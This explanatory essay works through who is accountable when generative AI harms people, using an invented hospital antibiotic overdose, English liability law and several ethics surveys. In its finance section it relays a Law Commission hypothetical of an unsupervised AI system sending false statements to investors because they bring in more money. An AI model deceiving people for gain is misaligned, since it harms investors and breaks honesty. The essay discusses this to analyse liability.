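# Who is accountable when generative AI causes harm in medicine, law and finance

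## Who is involved when generative AI causes harm, and what it means to be liable

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code in response to a request. Most of the products that doctors, lawyers and financial advisers use run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. *Generative AI in Medicine* (Shanmugam, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes clinicians using such models to draft notes, answer patients' messages and suggest diagnoses. The output reads fluently whether or not it is correct. A false passage that looks sound is called a hallucination, and when a professional relies on one, someone else may be harmed.

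In an invented case, a woman in hospital has a serious infection and failing kidneys. Her doctor asks a drafting assistant in the hospital's records system for an antibiotic order. The assistant returns an order for cefepime at a dose that would suit a patient with healthy kidneys, but this patient's kidneys clear the drug far more slowly. The doctor, who has eleven other patients to see, reads the order, finds it plausible and signs it. Over two days the drug builds up in the patient's blood, and she has seizures that leave lasting damage.

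### The chain behind the order

The model developer trained the language model and sells access to it. Its staff know in general that the model sometimes produces falsehoods, and they can retrain it, restrict its uses or publish warnings. They don't know about this patient and may not know that anyone uses the model for doses. A second company, the product builder, bought that access and made the drafting assistant. It knows what the tool is for, and it can test the tool on patients with poor kidney function, connect it to a dosing table or block dose suggestions.

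The hospital, as the deployer, chose the product, decided which wards would use it and set the rules for checking its output. It can run trials, train staff and switch the assistant off, but it usually cannot see inside the model. The doctor knows the patient and has the kidney results on the same screen. She can look up the dose and change it before signing, but she cannot tell how often the assistant gets such doses wrong unless somebody tells her. The patient could know almost nothing, perhaps not even that software drafted the order, and could control little beyond what she told the staff about her medical history.

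The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, works through a similar medical chain and finds that those closest to the patient do not necessarily have the most influence over the system. The healthcare provider can stop using the tool at any time but may have had little say in its design, while the firm that prepared the training data may have shaped the system a good deal without ever meeting a patient. Real chains can be longer, or one company can fill several of the roles. They can also be shorter. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a study of health workers, points out that anyone can open these tools in a browser without the hospital buying or approving them, in which case the hospital may be a deployer without knowing it.

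### Blame, answering and paying

Calling one of these parties "responsible" can mean that they deserve blame, that they owe an explanation, or that they owe money. Blame, or moral responsibility, depends on whether a person knew or should have known better, and could have acted otherwise. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, note that people can judge their own moral responsibility privately, whereas accountability requires someone else. They define accountability as having to justify one's conduct to a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or an employer, which questions the person and passes judgment.

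Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability as the forum's power to request information, discuss it and impose a sanction. His example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let twenty-five barons demand redress from the English king and use force if he refused. Kun holds that there is no accountability without the power to sanction. Novelli and colleagues also accept weaker arrangements that lack enforcement, though these are less useful to an injured patient.

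Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear another legal penalty. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats it as the legal part of accountability, but in practice an insurer can settle a claim without anybody explaining what happened. Liability doesn't require blame either, since strict liability (liability without proof of fault) can fall on a company whose staff did nothing wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) holds that a person first owes an explanation and is blamed only if that explanation is inadequate. If the assistant had displayed "adjusted for kidney function" beside the dose, the doctor might have a decent excuse, but the hospital might still have to pay. When nobody in the chain had enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed, philosophers call it a responsibility gap.

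The Law Commission explains that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. A claimant has to sue a person or a company instead.

### The legal routes

There are six main ways to hold someone accountable, and the details vary by country. England is a useful example because in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement does not bind the courts, and few cases about AI harm have reached them.

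Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that the law requires. It is the main route to liability where the parties have no contract, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a lawyer who sat on the taskforce's expert group.

Strict product liability lets an injured person recover from the producer of a defective product without proving carelessness, though she must still prove the defect and that it caused her injury. The Law Commission explains that this puts the cost on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. Whether software on its own counts as a product depends on the statute, and in England it probably does not at present. This matters because, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the person who suffers a loss, here the patient, usually bears it when nobody is at fault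 and no contract covers it.

Companies in the chain use contracts to divide the risk among themselves. They can promise a standard of performance, cap what they will pay, or give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses. A patient has no contract with the model developer, so these terms mostly determine who bears the cost after she has been paid. A law firm's client or a bank's customer normally has a contract with the firm or bank and can sue under it.

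An employer is liable for wrongs that its staff commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It requires a human wrongdoer, so a hospital can be vicariously liable for a careless doctor but not for a faulty program. English hospitals also owe patients a duty that they cannot hand to anyone else. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, gives the taskforce's example of a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability by showing that a defect was the developer's fault. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that holds even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing the tool. An injured patient in England may therefore have a fairly direct claim against the hospital, which can then try to recover the money from the developer.

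Professional discipline is separate from liability and does not compensate the patient. A licensing body can warn a doctor, restrict her practice or remove her from the register, even if no one has been injured. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 report that the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the United Kingdom, has received referrals over misuse of AI.

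Regulators can fine a company or restrict what it sells, and prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct fits a criminal offence. A fine normally goes to the state.

### Negligence, applied to the dose

A negligence claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and loss, which *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* lists as the elements of malpractice. In a civil court, she must show that her account is more likely to be true than not.

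Duty means that the defendant owed this patient care. The doctor and the hospital plainly did, but it is less clear whether the product builder and the model developer did. English judges have held since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) that manufacturers can owe duties to strangers, and the taskforce's lawyers think that a product builder can owe one too. Mandagere reports their example of a tool for reading scans, whose builder knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect, and harmful. A wrong dose is easier to catch than a missed shadow on a scan, so the builder of the drafting assistant has a somewhat better argument that it owed no duty. The model developer is more remote from the patient. According to Whittaker, such a company will usually escape liability for uses of a general-purpose model that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough.

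Breach means conduct below the required standard, which for the doctor is that of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty. Signing a cefepime order without checking it against the kidney results probably falls short, because hospital drug references exist for exactly that check. Other cases are harder. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a surgical society's white paper, asks whether a surgeon is negligent for following a flawed recommendation, and whether she is negligent for ignoring one that was better than her own judgment. The Law Commission raises the same question about diagnostic systems that outperform people. The argument against the hospital would be about how it chose, tested and supervised the assistant, and the argument against the builder would be about testing and warnings.

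To decide causation, the court first asks whether the injury would have happened "but for" the breach. If the doctor had checked the dose, she would almost certainly have changed it. Possibly nobody knows whether more tests would have led the builder to find and fix this particular error. The defendants may also argue that an infection this severe could have caused seizures anyway, and the builder may argue that the doctor's signature broke the chain of causation between its product and the harm.

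The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can reconstruct, and concludes that the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the exact mechanism need not be. A dosing error by a tool that drafts drug orders easily meets this test. Foreseeable harm alone does not make anyone liable, since a defendant who took all reasonable precautions has not breached a duty. When several parties each breached a duty and together caused one injury, English courts can relax the but-for test. Mishcon de Reya explains that it may then be enough that a party's breach "materially contributed" to the damage.

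Damage is the loss, such as lasting injury, lost wages or the cost of care. If a pharmacist had caught the order before anyone gave the drug, the patient would have no negligence claim, even though the doctor would have been just as careless.

### Why generative output is hard to trace

A misprinted dosing chart would raise all of these questions too, but an expert could show the chart in court. An assistant's answer can be harder to examine because the assistant may have produced it only once.

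At each step a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and most products pick among the likely ones partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave three antibiotic cases for patients with kidney trouble to the free versions of six chatbots in mid-2025. Each investigator repeated the prompts three times with one product. The daily dose was sometimes identical, but at the other extreme the highest dose was eleven times the lowest. Newer models have since replaced those products, so the figures don't show today's error rates.

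Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, had two small models place orders in a simulated records system, running each task five times with identical inputs. In one of four set-ups, the recorded value, dose or test target varied between runs in 28 of the 43 tasks that produced any order. None varied in the other three set-ups. The researchers claim only that such divergence exists. With the random element switched off, their models repeated themselves exactly, so some of the variation depends on a setting that the product builder chooses. Tighter instructions also help. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* reports that the first version of a dosing tool gave identical answers to identical cases 77.3% of the time, rising to 86.7% after its makers refined the prompt.

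This makes breach difficult for the patient's lawyers to prove. A well-tested tool can still produce a rare bad answer, so one bad dose does not show that the builder was careless. The tool may also give a good answer when the request is re-run, which does not show that the doctor typed the wrong number herself. An expert would have to repeat the request many times to estimate how often the error appears. Mandagere notes that English courts may accept such experiments to fill gaps in the evidence.

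The experiment works only on the same system, though, and an expert whom the patient hires eighteen months later may well be testing a different one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes providers changing a hosted model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), its safety rules or the surrounding infrastructure without changing the version. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends that programmers request a dated snapshot of a model and record which one they used, because a general name fetches whatever is current. Even a dated snapshot may behave differently over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model with fixed weights in June and August and found that, at a low-effort setting, it went from using its extra reasoning step in 59% of runs to never using it. Nakao (2025), in *Accountability of Generative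 AI*, adds that when results change, a user cannot easily tell whether their own wording or the company's update was the cause.

Good logs would solve part of this. They would record the request, the patient data that reached the model, the exact output, the model version and settings, and the doctor's edits. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* also calls for recording a stable model version for every output. If the hospital kept only the signed order, nobody can show whether the assistant proposed the dose or whether the kidney results ever reached it. The Law Commission warns that a model's account of its own output is unreliable, so asking the model afterwards is no substitute for a log. The Commission also expects victims to need costly experts and to have trouble getting information protected as trade secrets. Mandagere explains that an English court can read the claimant's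 evidence generously and the defendant's critically if the defendant's own breach created the gap in the evidence. The taskforce suggests this could cover a builder that should have recorded inputs and did not.

Missing records weaken some claims more than others. To prove the doctor's breach, the patient needs the signed order, the kidney results and a drug reference, and ordinary hospital files contain the first two. But she lacks the evidence she needs against the builder and the model developer. Poor logging therefore probably shifts claims toward the people nearest the patient, whatever their share of the fault.

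### How medicine, law and finance differ

The typical medical case involves a licensed professional, a bodily injury and a dispute over what caused it. In law, if a lawyer files a precedent invented by a language model, the false citation appears under the lawyer's name and is easy to trace. The Law Commission regards such cases as fairly straightforward because citations are easy to check. It says the lawyer will almost certainly have breached professional rules and may face a negligence claim or even proceedings for contempt of court. Because lawyers owe duties to the court as well as to the client, a court can act on the filing even if the client lost nothing.

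Harm in finance mostly involves regulated firms and lost money. English courts are more cautious about negligence claims for purely financial loss than for injury, so accountability depends more on contracts and regulators. Variable output is itself a problem for actuaries, who calculate insurance and pension risks. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) describes reproducible results as a professional and regulatory expectation for them. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors with no employee reading the messages. The system sends false statements because they bring in more money. To convict the company of the relevant offence, a prosecutor would have to show that it knew the statements were false or recklessly ran the risk that they were, and the Commission thinks either could be hard to prove.

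## What Mittelstadt et al. (2016) and Huang et al. (2023) say about human responsibility

Two widely cited surveys supply much of the vocabulary for arguing about who should answer for AI. Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues (2016) mapped the academic debate about algorithms in *The ethics of algorithms*. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed AI ethics as a whole in *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, which has 310 Scopus citations according to Lingnan University's record. Both papers usefully sort ethical problems into categories, but neither offers an operating scheme of human control or a rule for dividing liability, so a hospital's lawyer could not rely on either to settle who pays for the cefepime overdose.

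### The 2016 map

Mittelstadt and colleagues wrote about software that turns data into evidence for a conclusion and then prompts an action based on that evidence. A credit-scoring program, for example, turns payment records into a score, and the bank refuses a loan because of it. Three of the six concerns they identify are about the evidence, two are about the effects of the action, and the sixth, traceability, applies to the other five.

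Evidence can be inconclusive because learning algorithms find correlations and express their results as probabilities. A pattern that holds for a population may be a poor basis for a decision about one person in it. Evidence is inscrutable when the people relying on it cannot see how the software got from the data to the conclusion. It is misguided when the data were poor, since a conclusion can't be more reliable or more neutral than the data behind it.

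All of this could apply to the woman with failing kidneys. The assistant may have proposed a dose that is common in writing about cefepime, which is weak evidence of what she needed. The doctor could not see whether the kidney results had affected the answer. If those results never reached the model, even a much better one could not have based its answer on them.

An outcome can be unfair even if the evidence behind it is sound. For example, a tool that doses most patients correctly but overdoses people with kidney disease puts that group at greater risk, however accurate it is on average. Mittelstadt et al. (2016) use "transformative effects" to mean slower changes in how people make choices and what they can keep private. On a ward, the equivalent might be doctors who gradually stop working out doses themselves.

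Traceability is the ability to find both the cause of a harm and the people responsible for it. *The Ethics of Algorithms* (Tsamados et al., 2021), an update of Mittelstadt et al. (2016) with the same main title and some of the same authors, explains why this is difficult. Problems with evidence and effects hide the cause, and many separate people design, develop and deploy the software. Good logs would help find the cause, but even with perfect logs, somebody would still have to decide whether anyone named in them deserved blame. Mittelstadt et al. cared most about this moral question.

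### When blame is fair

Mittelstadt et al. (2016) start from the traditional view that blame is fair only if a person had some control over the action and carried it out intentionally. A programmer who writes every rule by hand meets this condition fairly easily, since she can explain what the program will do and could have written it differently. The condition is harder to meet with learning systems, because they derive their own rules from data and their designers may be unable to predict those rules. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the resulting responsibility gap in 2004, and Mittelstadt et al. build on his work.

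The doctor in the cefepime case controlled her signature and meant to sign, although she did not mean to hurt anyone. The product builder's staff controlled the assistant's design but were not involved in this order, and the model developer's staff were even further removed from it. Taken at face value, the condition points to the doctor, largely because she acted last.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also doubted that human oversight can work for opaque systems, since someone who cannot follow how a system reaches its results may be unable to tell when it has gone wrong. They cited the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's worry that people kept "in the loop" are often badly placed to step in. This argument is strong for a tool that flags tumours too faint for a radiologist to see, but weaker for the cefepime order, which the doctor could have checked without understanding the model. Opacity matters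 less when someone can verify an answer independently, as they can with a lot of generative output in medicine and law.

The group also distinguished two ways software can malfunction. Dysfunction is a failure to do what the designers intended. Misfunction is doing what they intended but with harmful side effects that comparable software could avoid while doing the same job.

If the product builder designed the assistant to adjust doses for kidney function and it did not, that is dysfunction, and an investigator would look first at the builder's testing. If the builder designed it only to format orders and left the doses to the doctor, the assistant did its job. But it still misfunctioned if a rival product could look doses up in a table and draft the order just as quickly. An investigator would then ask why the builder did not block dose suggestions and why the hospital chose this product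 over the rival.

Applying either label requires knowing what the software was for. The developer built the model to produce plausible text in answer to almost any request, and a wrong but plausible drug dose fits that purpose.

Mittelstadt et al. (2016) reported that the literature contained no method for dividing blame across a network of people and algorithms. Some writers treat the algorithm itself as a moral agent, which lets people shift blame onto it. Others hold designers responsible for whatever the algorithm does, however unpredictable. Mittelstadt et al. found neither position satisfactory.

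### The 2023 overview

The 2023 date on Huang et al. is a little misleading because the survey was finished before ChatGPT was released. Huang and colleagues submitted it in September 2021. The journal accepted it on 23 July 2022 and put it online five days later, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, but didn't include it in an issue until August 2023. Two of the four authors work for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and a joint project between Huawei and their co-authors' university paid for part of the research.

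They wrote mainly for newcomers to the field. After going through four earlier ways of classifying the ethical issues and finding each one incomplete or cumbersome, they proposed their own, which sorts issues by what AI affects:

- individuals, through their safety, privacy, autonomy and dignity
- society, through fairness, accountability, transparency, surveillance, human control, democracy, jobs and relationships
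- the environment, through energy, raw materials and pollution

Under this scheme, the patient's seizures are an individual issue because they concern her safety, while accountability for them is a societal issue, listed with surveillance and job losses. The categories therefore do little to help a reader connect an injury to the person accountable for it.

Huang and colleagues also match ethical issues to the stage of a system's life where they tend to arise, so that developers can deal with them early. The five stages suit the drafting assistant reasonably well. In *business analysis*, the product builder decides what problem to solve and how to measure success. If success means only minutes saved per order, the ethical problems have arguably already begun. In *data engineering*, the builder's staff collect and clean data, and in *modelling* they train and evaluate the system. *Deployment*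 connects it to the hospital's records, and the kidney results might go missing at this stage. *Operation and monitoring* means continuing to measure how the system performs, and returning it to an earlier stage or withdrawing it if necessary.

An investigator could use the five stages as a checklist of places to look for the error, but the stages don't show who is responsible for each one. If the hospital and the builder each assumed that the other was doing the monitoring, the investigator couldn't tell from the stages which of them was wrong.

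Huang et al. (2023) collected 146 sets of AI ethics guidelines that governments, companies, universities and other bodies had issued since 2015, 53 of them in 2018. They drew out eleven principles and saw the guidelines converging on five: transparency, fairness and justice, responsibility, avoiding harm, and privacy. The other six are beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, solidarity, sustainability, trust and dignity. Later in the survey, however, they write that organisations have not reached a consensus and that it is unclear which common principles AI should follow, so the agreement may be mostly about wording.

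The most relevant principle is that "the designers, developers, owners, and operators of AI are responsible and accountable" for what a system does, including any harm. It also requires that outsiders be able to audit the system, which would have given the patient's lawyers at least some logs. But the four roles are hard to match to the parties. The owner could be the builder, which owns the assistant's code, or the hospital, which owns a licence to use it. The operator could be the hospital or the doctor. The group adds users in the next sentence, so the list includes everyone involved except the patient, without indicating how much each of them is responsible for.

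Huang and colleagues also call for human control, writing that development "must have safeguards to ensure the controllability of AI systems by humans". When they review a study for the European Parliament, they link controllability mainly to fears of a superintelligence that escapes human control. The patient had seizures even though the drafting assistant easily met this requirement, since the doctor could change or reject any order and the hospital could switch the assistant off.

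### Sharing responsibility among several parties

For a case like the overdose, the two surveys offer no rule for sharing responsibility, no test of whether the person overseeing a system can detect its errors, no route to compensation, and no coverage of general-purpose models whose uses the developer does not determine. Both surveys were meant to describe a field, so it would be unfair to call these gaps mistakes. Some of the 2016 authors have since worked on parts of these gaps.

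Mittelstadt et al. (2016) acknowledged that there was no rule for sharing responsibility. Huang et al. (2023) also describe this problem, calling it "the problem of many hands". A bad result may come from the code, the data, improper operation or something else, and different people are behind each.

Tsamados and colleagues updated Mittelstadt et al. (2016). Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi worked on both papers, but Mittelstadt did not work on the update. The new search covered November 2016 to March 2020 and found 4,891 papers. The team read 118 of them in full, along with 37 other works, and kept all six concerns from the 2016 map.

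The boldest proposal they report is Floridi's own. He would by default assign full moral responsibility to every agent causally relevant to what the network did, though the assignment could be overridden. He based the idea partly on strict liability and partly on back-propagation, which traces an error backwards through a neural network so that each part can be adjusted. He also drew on the logicians' notion of common knowledge, in which everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. The proposal aims to correct mistakes and improve everyone's conduct, without considering intention or assigning punishment or reward.

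This is very different from the 2016 condition that blame requires control and intention. In the cefepime case, the doctor, the hospital, the builder and the model developer would all begin with full responsibility. None of them could avoid it by arguing that the model was opaque or that somebody else acted last, and each would have a reason to fix its own part. That seems better than a condition that places most of the blame on the doctor.

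Floridi's proposal is an incomplete way of sharing responsibility, though. It holds all four parties fully responsible by default without dividing responsibility among them, so a doctor who skipped an obvious check starts in the same position as an engineer who trained the model two years earlier. Much then depends on what counts as a good enough reason to override that default, which Tsamados and colleagues do not specify. Since Floridi separated his proposal from punishment and reward, he might fairly reply that it was never meant to settle how much each party pays, but the hospital and the builder will still want to know their shares.

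Tsamados and colleagues also describe "agency laundering", a term from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham for distancing oneself from a morally suspect act by blaming an algorithm. In their example, journalists at the American investigative news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's advertising system offered an antisemitic category with more than 2,200 members. The system suggested further categories to enlarge the audience, and Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. After the journalists published the story, Facebook said that algorithms had created the categories and that it had never intended them to be used this way. A hospital that told the patient's family "the assistant got the dose wrong" would be doing much the same. One reply in the literature they reviewed is that an organisation should take responsibility for its algorithms, however opaque, because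 it can test and validate them before using them.

### Whether the overseer could have caught the error

Human control protects a patient only if the person in control notices when to use it. Huang et al. (2023) devote a section to methods for evaluating ethical AI, and consider theirs the first review of such methods. All the methods they describe test the AI system rather than the person overseeing it.

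In the Moral Turing Test, a questioner puts moral questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the questioner cannot tell them apart. In a later version, the questioner compares pairs of actions, one by a person and one by a machine. The machine passes if the questioner does not judge it less moral more often than the person. Other tests compare a system's answers with those of ethicists or ordinary people. Formal verification uses a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings to check whether the system always satisfies a stated property. If it does not, the check usually produces a counterexample.

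A builder might use verification to prove that a cefepime dosing module never exceeds a given limit for a given level of kidney function. This is realistic for a module that reads from a table, but much harder for a language model writing free text. Even a complete set of such tests would not measure how often a doctor with eleven other patients catches a wrong dose. To measure that, someone would have to put known errors among the drafts and count how many the doctors correct. Researchers have since run experiments roughly like this.

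The later papers give reasons to expect doctors to miss some errors. Tsamados and colleagues warn that when systems offer little explanation, clinicians may avoid questioning a suggestion even if it looks odd to them. They link this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) add a problem specific to language models. They think the greatest risk comes from small inaccuracies and oversimplifications in a confident tone, which can convince experts as well as laypeople. The doctor would probably have questioned an absurd dose, but she had less reason to question a normal dose for the wrong patient because it looked like every other order she signs.

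Companies have asked users to check chatbots' answers themselves. Wachter and colleagues collected the notices shown on chatbots in 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts", and Microsoft told Bing users to double-check before making decisions. Wachter and colleagues consider such notices meek and easy to miss. A warning also does not show that users can find the errors.

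An institution could oversee the system instead of a tired individual, but the record of institutional oversight is not encouraging. Tsamados and colleagues describe an independent panel at DeepMind Health, the medical arm of Google's AI laboratory, that had unrestricted access to the company until Google ended the arrangement in 2019. They also cite the view that no single ethics committee can realistically guarantee the quality and integrity of such work.

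### From responsibility to compensation

In their 2023 survey, Huang and colleagues say accountability is needed so that victims "can receive adequate compensation". Elsewhere, they define it as a duty on whoever is legally or politically responsible to provide "some form of justification or compensation". Because of the "or", a company could satisfy this definition by explaining itself to a harmed patient without paying anything.

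The legal measures that Huang et al. (2023) list would not much help an injured person seeking compensation, because none is mainly about paying people for injuries. They are the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation, a 2017 American bill on automated vehicles, Brazil's 2018 data protection law, and the EU's AI Act as the European Commission proposed it in 2021. Huang et al. write that the United States passed the vehicle bill, but it passed only the House of Representatives and never became law. They mention negligence and product liability when summarising the study for the European Parliament, with self-driving cars as the example, but do not discuss them further. Mittelstadt et al. (2016) were concerned with moral responsibility, so they had even less reason to discuss who pays.

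Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, addressed the problem more directly. By then, at least 84 initiatives had issued ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that these closely resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt objected that AI developers had borrowed the principles without the arrangements that make them work in medicine, and he named four things that AI development lacked.

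AI development lacks medicine's common aim, which is backed by fiduciary duties, or legal duties to put someone else's interests before one's own. A doctor owes these duties to her patients, while a company and its employees owe them mainly to shareholders. AI development also lacks a long professional history with settled norms. The American Medical Association has been revising its code of ethics since 1847, often after scandals, and software engineering has no comparable account of good conduct. Mittelstadt also found no proven method for turning principles into practice. A word such as "fairness" can mean several incompatible things, and developers have to choose among them as they see fit.

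The remaining issue is legal and professional accountability. A doctor can face malpractice claims and lose her licence, but in most countries people don't need a licence to write software. The ACM and the IEEE, the main professional associations for computing, can expel members, but those members can carry on working as before.

Mittelstadt supports this with research on codes of conduct. One study found that the ACM's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. These findings are relevant to the 2023 survey because Huang and colleagues list the ACM's code among the standards for evaluating AI and present it as a basis for correcting violations.

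The argument helps explain why the doctor in the cefepime case is so exposed. She has duties to the patient, a professional standard to meet and a licence to lose, while the engineers at the two companies have nothing equivalent. A legal system that relied on professional accountability alone would concentrate it on her, even if the builder could have prevented the error more cheaply. Mittelstadt similarly calls it a "regulatory oddity" that states license professions but not the people who build systems to augment or replace them.

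As a remedy, he proposes licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with systems built for the public sector. He admits that licensing such a varied workforce would be difficult and that earlier proposals had made little progress. He also wants ethicists to examine companies and their business models, because focusing on individual wrongdoers draws attention away from their employers.

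The comparison has limits. Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals also face commercial pressure and that medical ethics has not prevented serious abuses. He was writing five years before the EU adopted its AI Act. Software companies have no professional board and their staff have no licences, but the ordinary law of negligence still applies to them. Licensing would not itself compensate the patient, but it might help her indirectly by giving courts a professional standard for judging the builder's engineers. Mittelstadt notes that software engineering currently has no well-defined standard of care.

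### Models without a fixed purpose

The five stages in the 2023 survey begin with a company that knows which business problem it wants to solve. The product builder fits that description because it set out to draft hospital orders, but the model developer does not, since other companies will use its model for anything from marketing copy to drug orders. A developer that doesn't know its model is used for cefepime dosing cannot choose a measure of success for that use. Neither survey accounts for such a company. This is largely because of when they were written, though large general-purpose language models already existed when Huang and colleagues were writing.

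Wachter and colleagues address these companies directly. Their central idea is "careless speech", which is output that answers a factual request authoritatively but without proper care for the truth. Such output may contain errors or inventions, cite sources that do not support it, give no sign of uncertainty, or be accurate but leave out vital context. In August 2023, for instance, they asked ChatGPT for a pirate-style biography of one of the paper's lead authors, and it got his birthplace wrong. That model is old by today's standards, and the paper's claims about how often models err are probably more out of date than its legal argument.

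The cefepime order closely matches part of the definition because it left out vital context, the patient's failing kidneys. The doctor relied on the draft order as a statement of the right dose, so it seems rather technical to object that an order is an instruction and doesn't answer a factual question.

Wachter and colleagues searched EU law for existing duties to tell the truth and found few. Most apply to particular sectors, professions or state institutions, and seldom to private companies. The researchers therefore propose a new legal duty for providers of language models to minimise careless speech. They base this partly on a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Providers might have to signal uncertainty, tune their models towards reliable sources and represent a wider range of views. The duty would cover general-purpose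 models and the commercial products built on them, so it would apply to both companies behind the drafting assistant, and the model developer could no longer argue in its defence that it had no particular use in mind.

Wachter and colleagues, however, are mainly worried about slow damage to science, education and public debate as small errors accumulate. They set aside downstream harm to individuals, such as financial loss, because they think existing law already deals with it. That looks optimistic in the cefepime case, because lawyers in England expect that model developers will usually escape liability for uses they could not foresee. A duty of truthfulness might help the patient if a court treated a breach of it as evidence of carelessness. But she would still have to prove the breach, and the developer could have met the duty and still supplied the model that got her dose wrong.

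## Theories of human control and blame

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot fairly be held responsible for everything those machines do, because neither can predict it. His examples included office lifts, a toy robot and a Mars rover, and he treated moral and legal responsibility together. Mittelstadt et al. (2016) took the idea of a responsibility gap from this argument.

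### The argument for a gap

Matthias reasons roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible only for what she controls. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from the maker to the operator. The operator answers for the machine while it behaves as the manual describes, and the maker answers if it does not.
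3. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, often after delivery, so no manual can describe it fully and the maker cannot inspect what it has learned.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has better information than they do, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

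If Matthias is right, nobody can fairly be held responsible for some harms, and such harms will become more common as machines that adapt after delivery spread. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer replies that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery, and Matthias thinks this is a good excuse.

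Some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, nobody blames him. Society covers such losses through taxes and insurance. Matthias worried that learning machines would make such accidents much more common.

The argument fits the cefepime overdose only in part. Matthias based much of it on machines that keep learning in use, whereas a language model usually keeps the same weights until its developer updates it. His point about neural networks still applies, since engineers can test a network but cannot look inside it to see what information it contains or lacks. His premise about supervision fits worst, because hospitals use drafting assistants on the assumption that a doctor will check each draft. Matthias dismissed the idea of an expert checking every result because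 his example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, is useful where there is no expert.

### Answering for the decision to deploy

Someone who cannot predict what a machine will do may still know that it is unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She doesn't control how it lands, but she is responsible for the result because she chose to rely on the coin. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible for it because he could have decided not to drink.

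Matthias anticipated part of this reply. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without advertising its dangers, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. He also says that a statistical fact, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, does not help with responsibility because it does not rule out errors. But such facts do seem to help. A hospital that knows its assistant gets one dose in a thousand wrong does not control the individual dose, but it still controls the risk, because it can compare that error rate with its doctors' rate, add checks, or decline to buy the tool.

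The reply is also limited because deploying a useful tool with known flaws may be reasonable, whereas drunk driving is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. A hospital that weighed the risk properly and warned its doctors would have to explain its choice to an injured patient, but it might have a good explanation. The reply also applies only to people who knew about the risk and had a real choice. A junior doctor whose employer installed the assistant last month did not decide to deploy it, although she did decide to sign the order.

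*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. The second claim is plausible for compensation, since it does not depend on blame.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a standard for how much control people must keep. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their definition on a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that responds to reasons and that she has accepted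 as her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to people and machines working together, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

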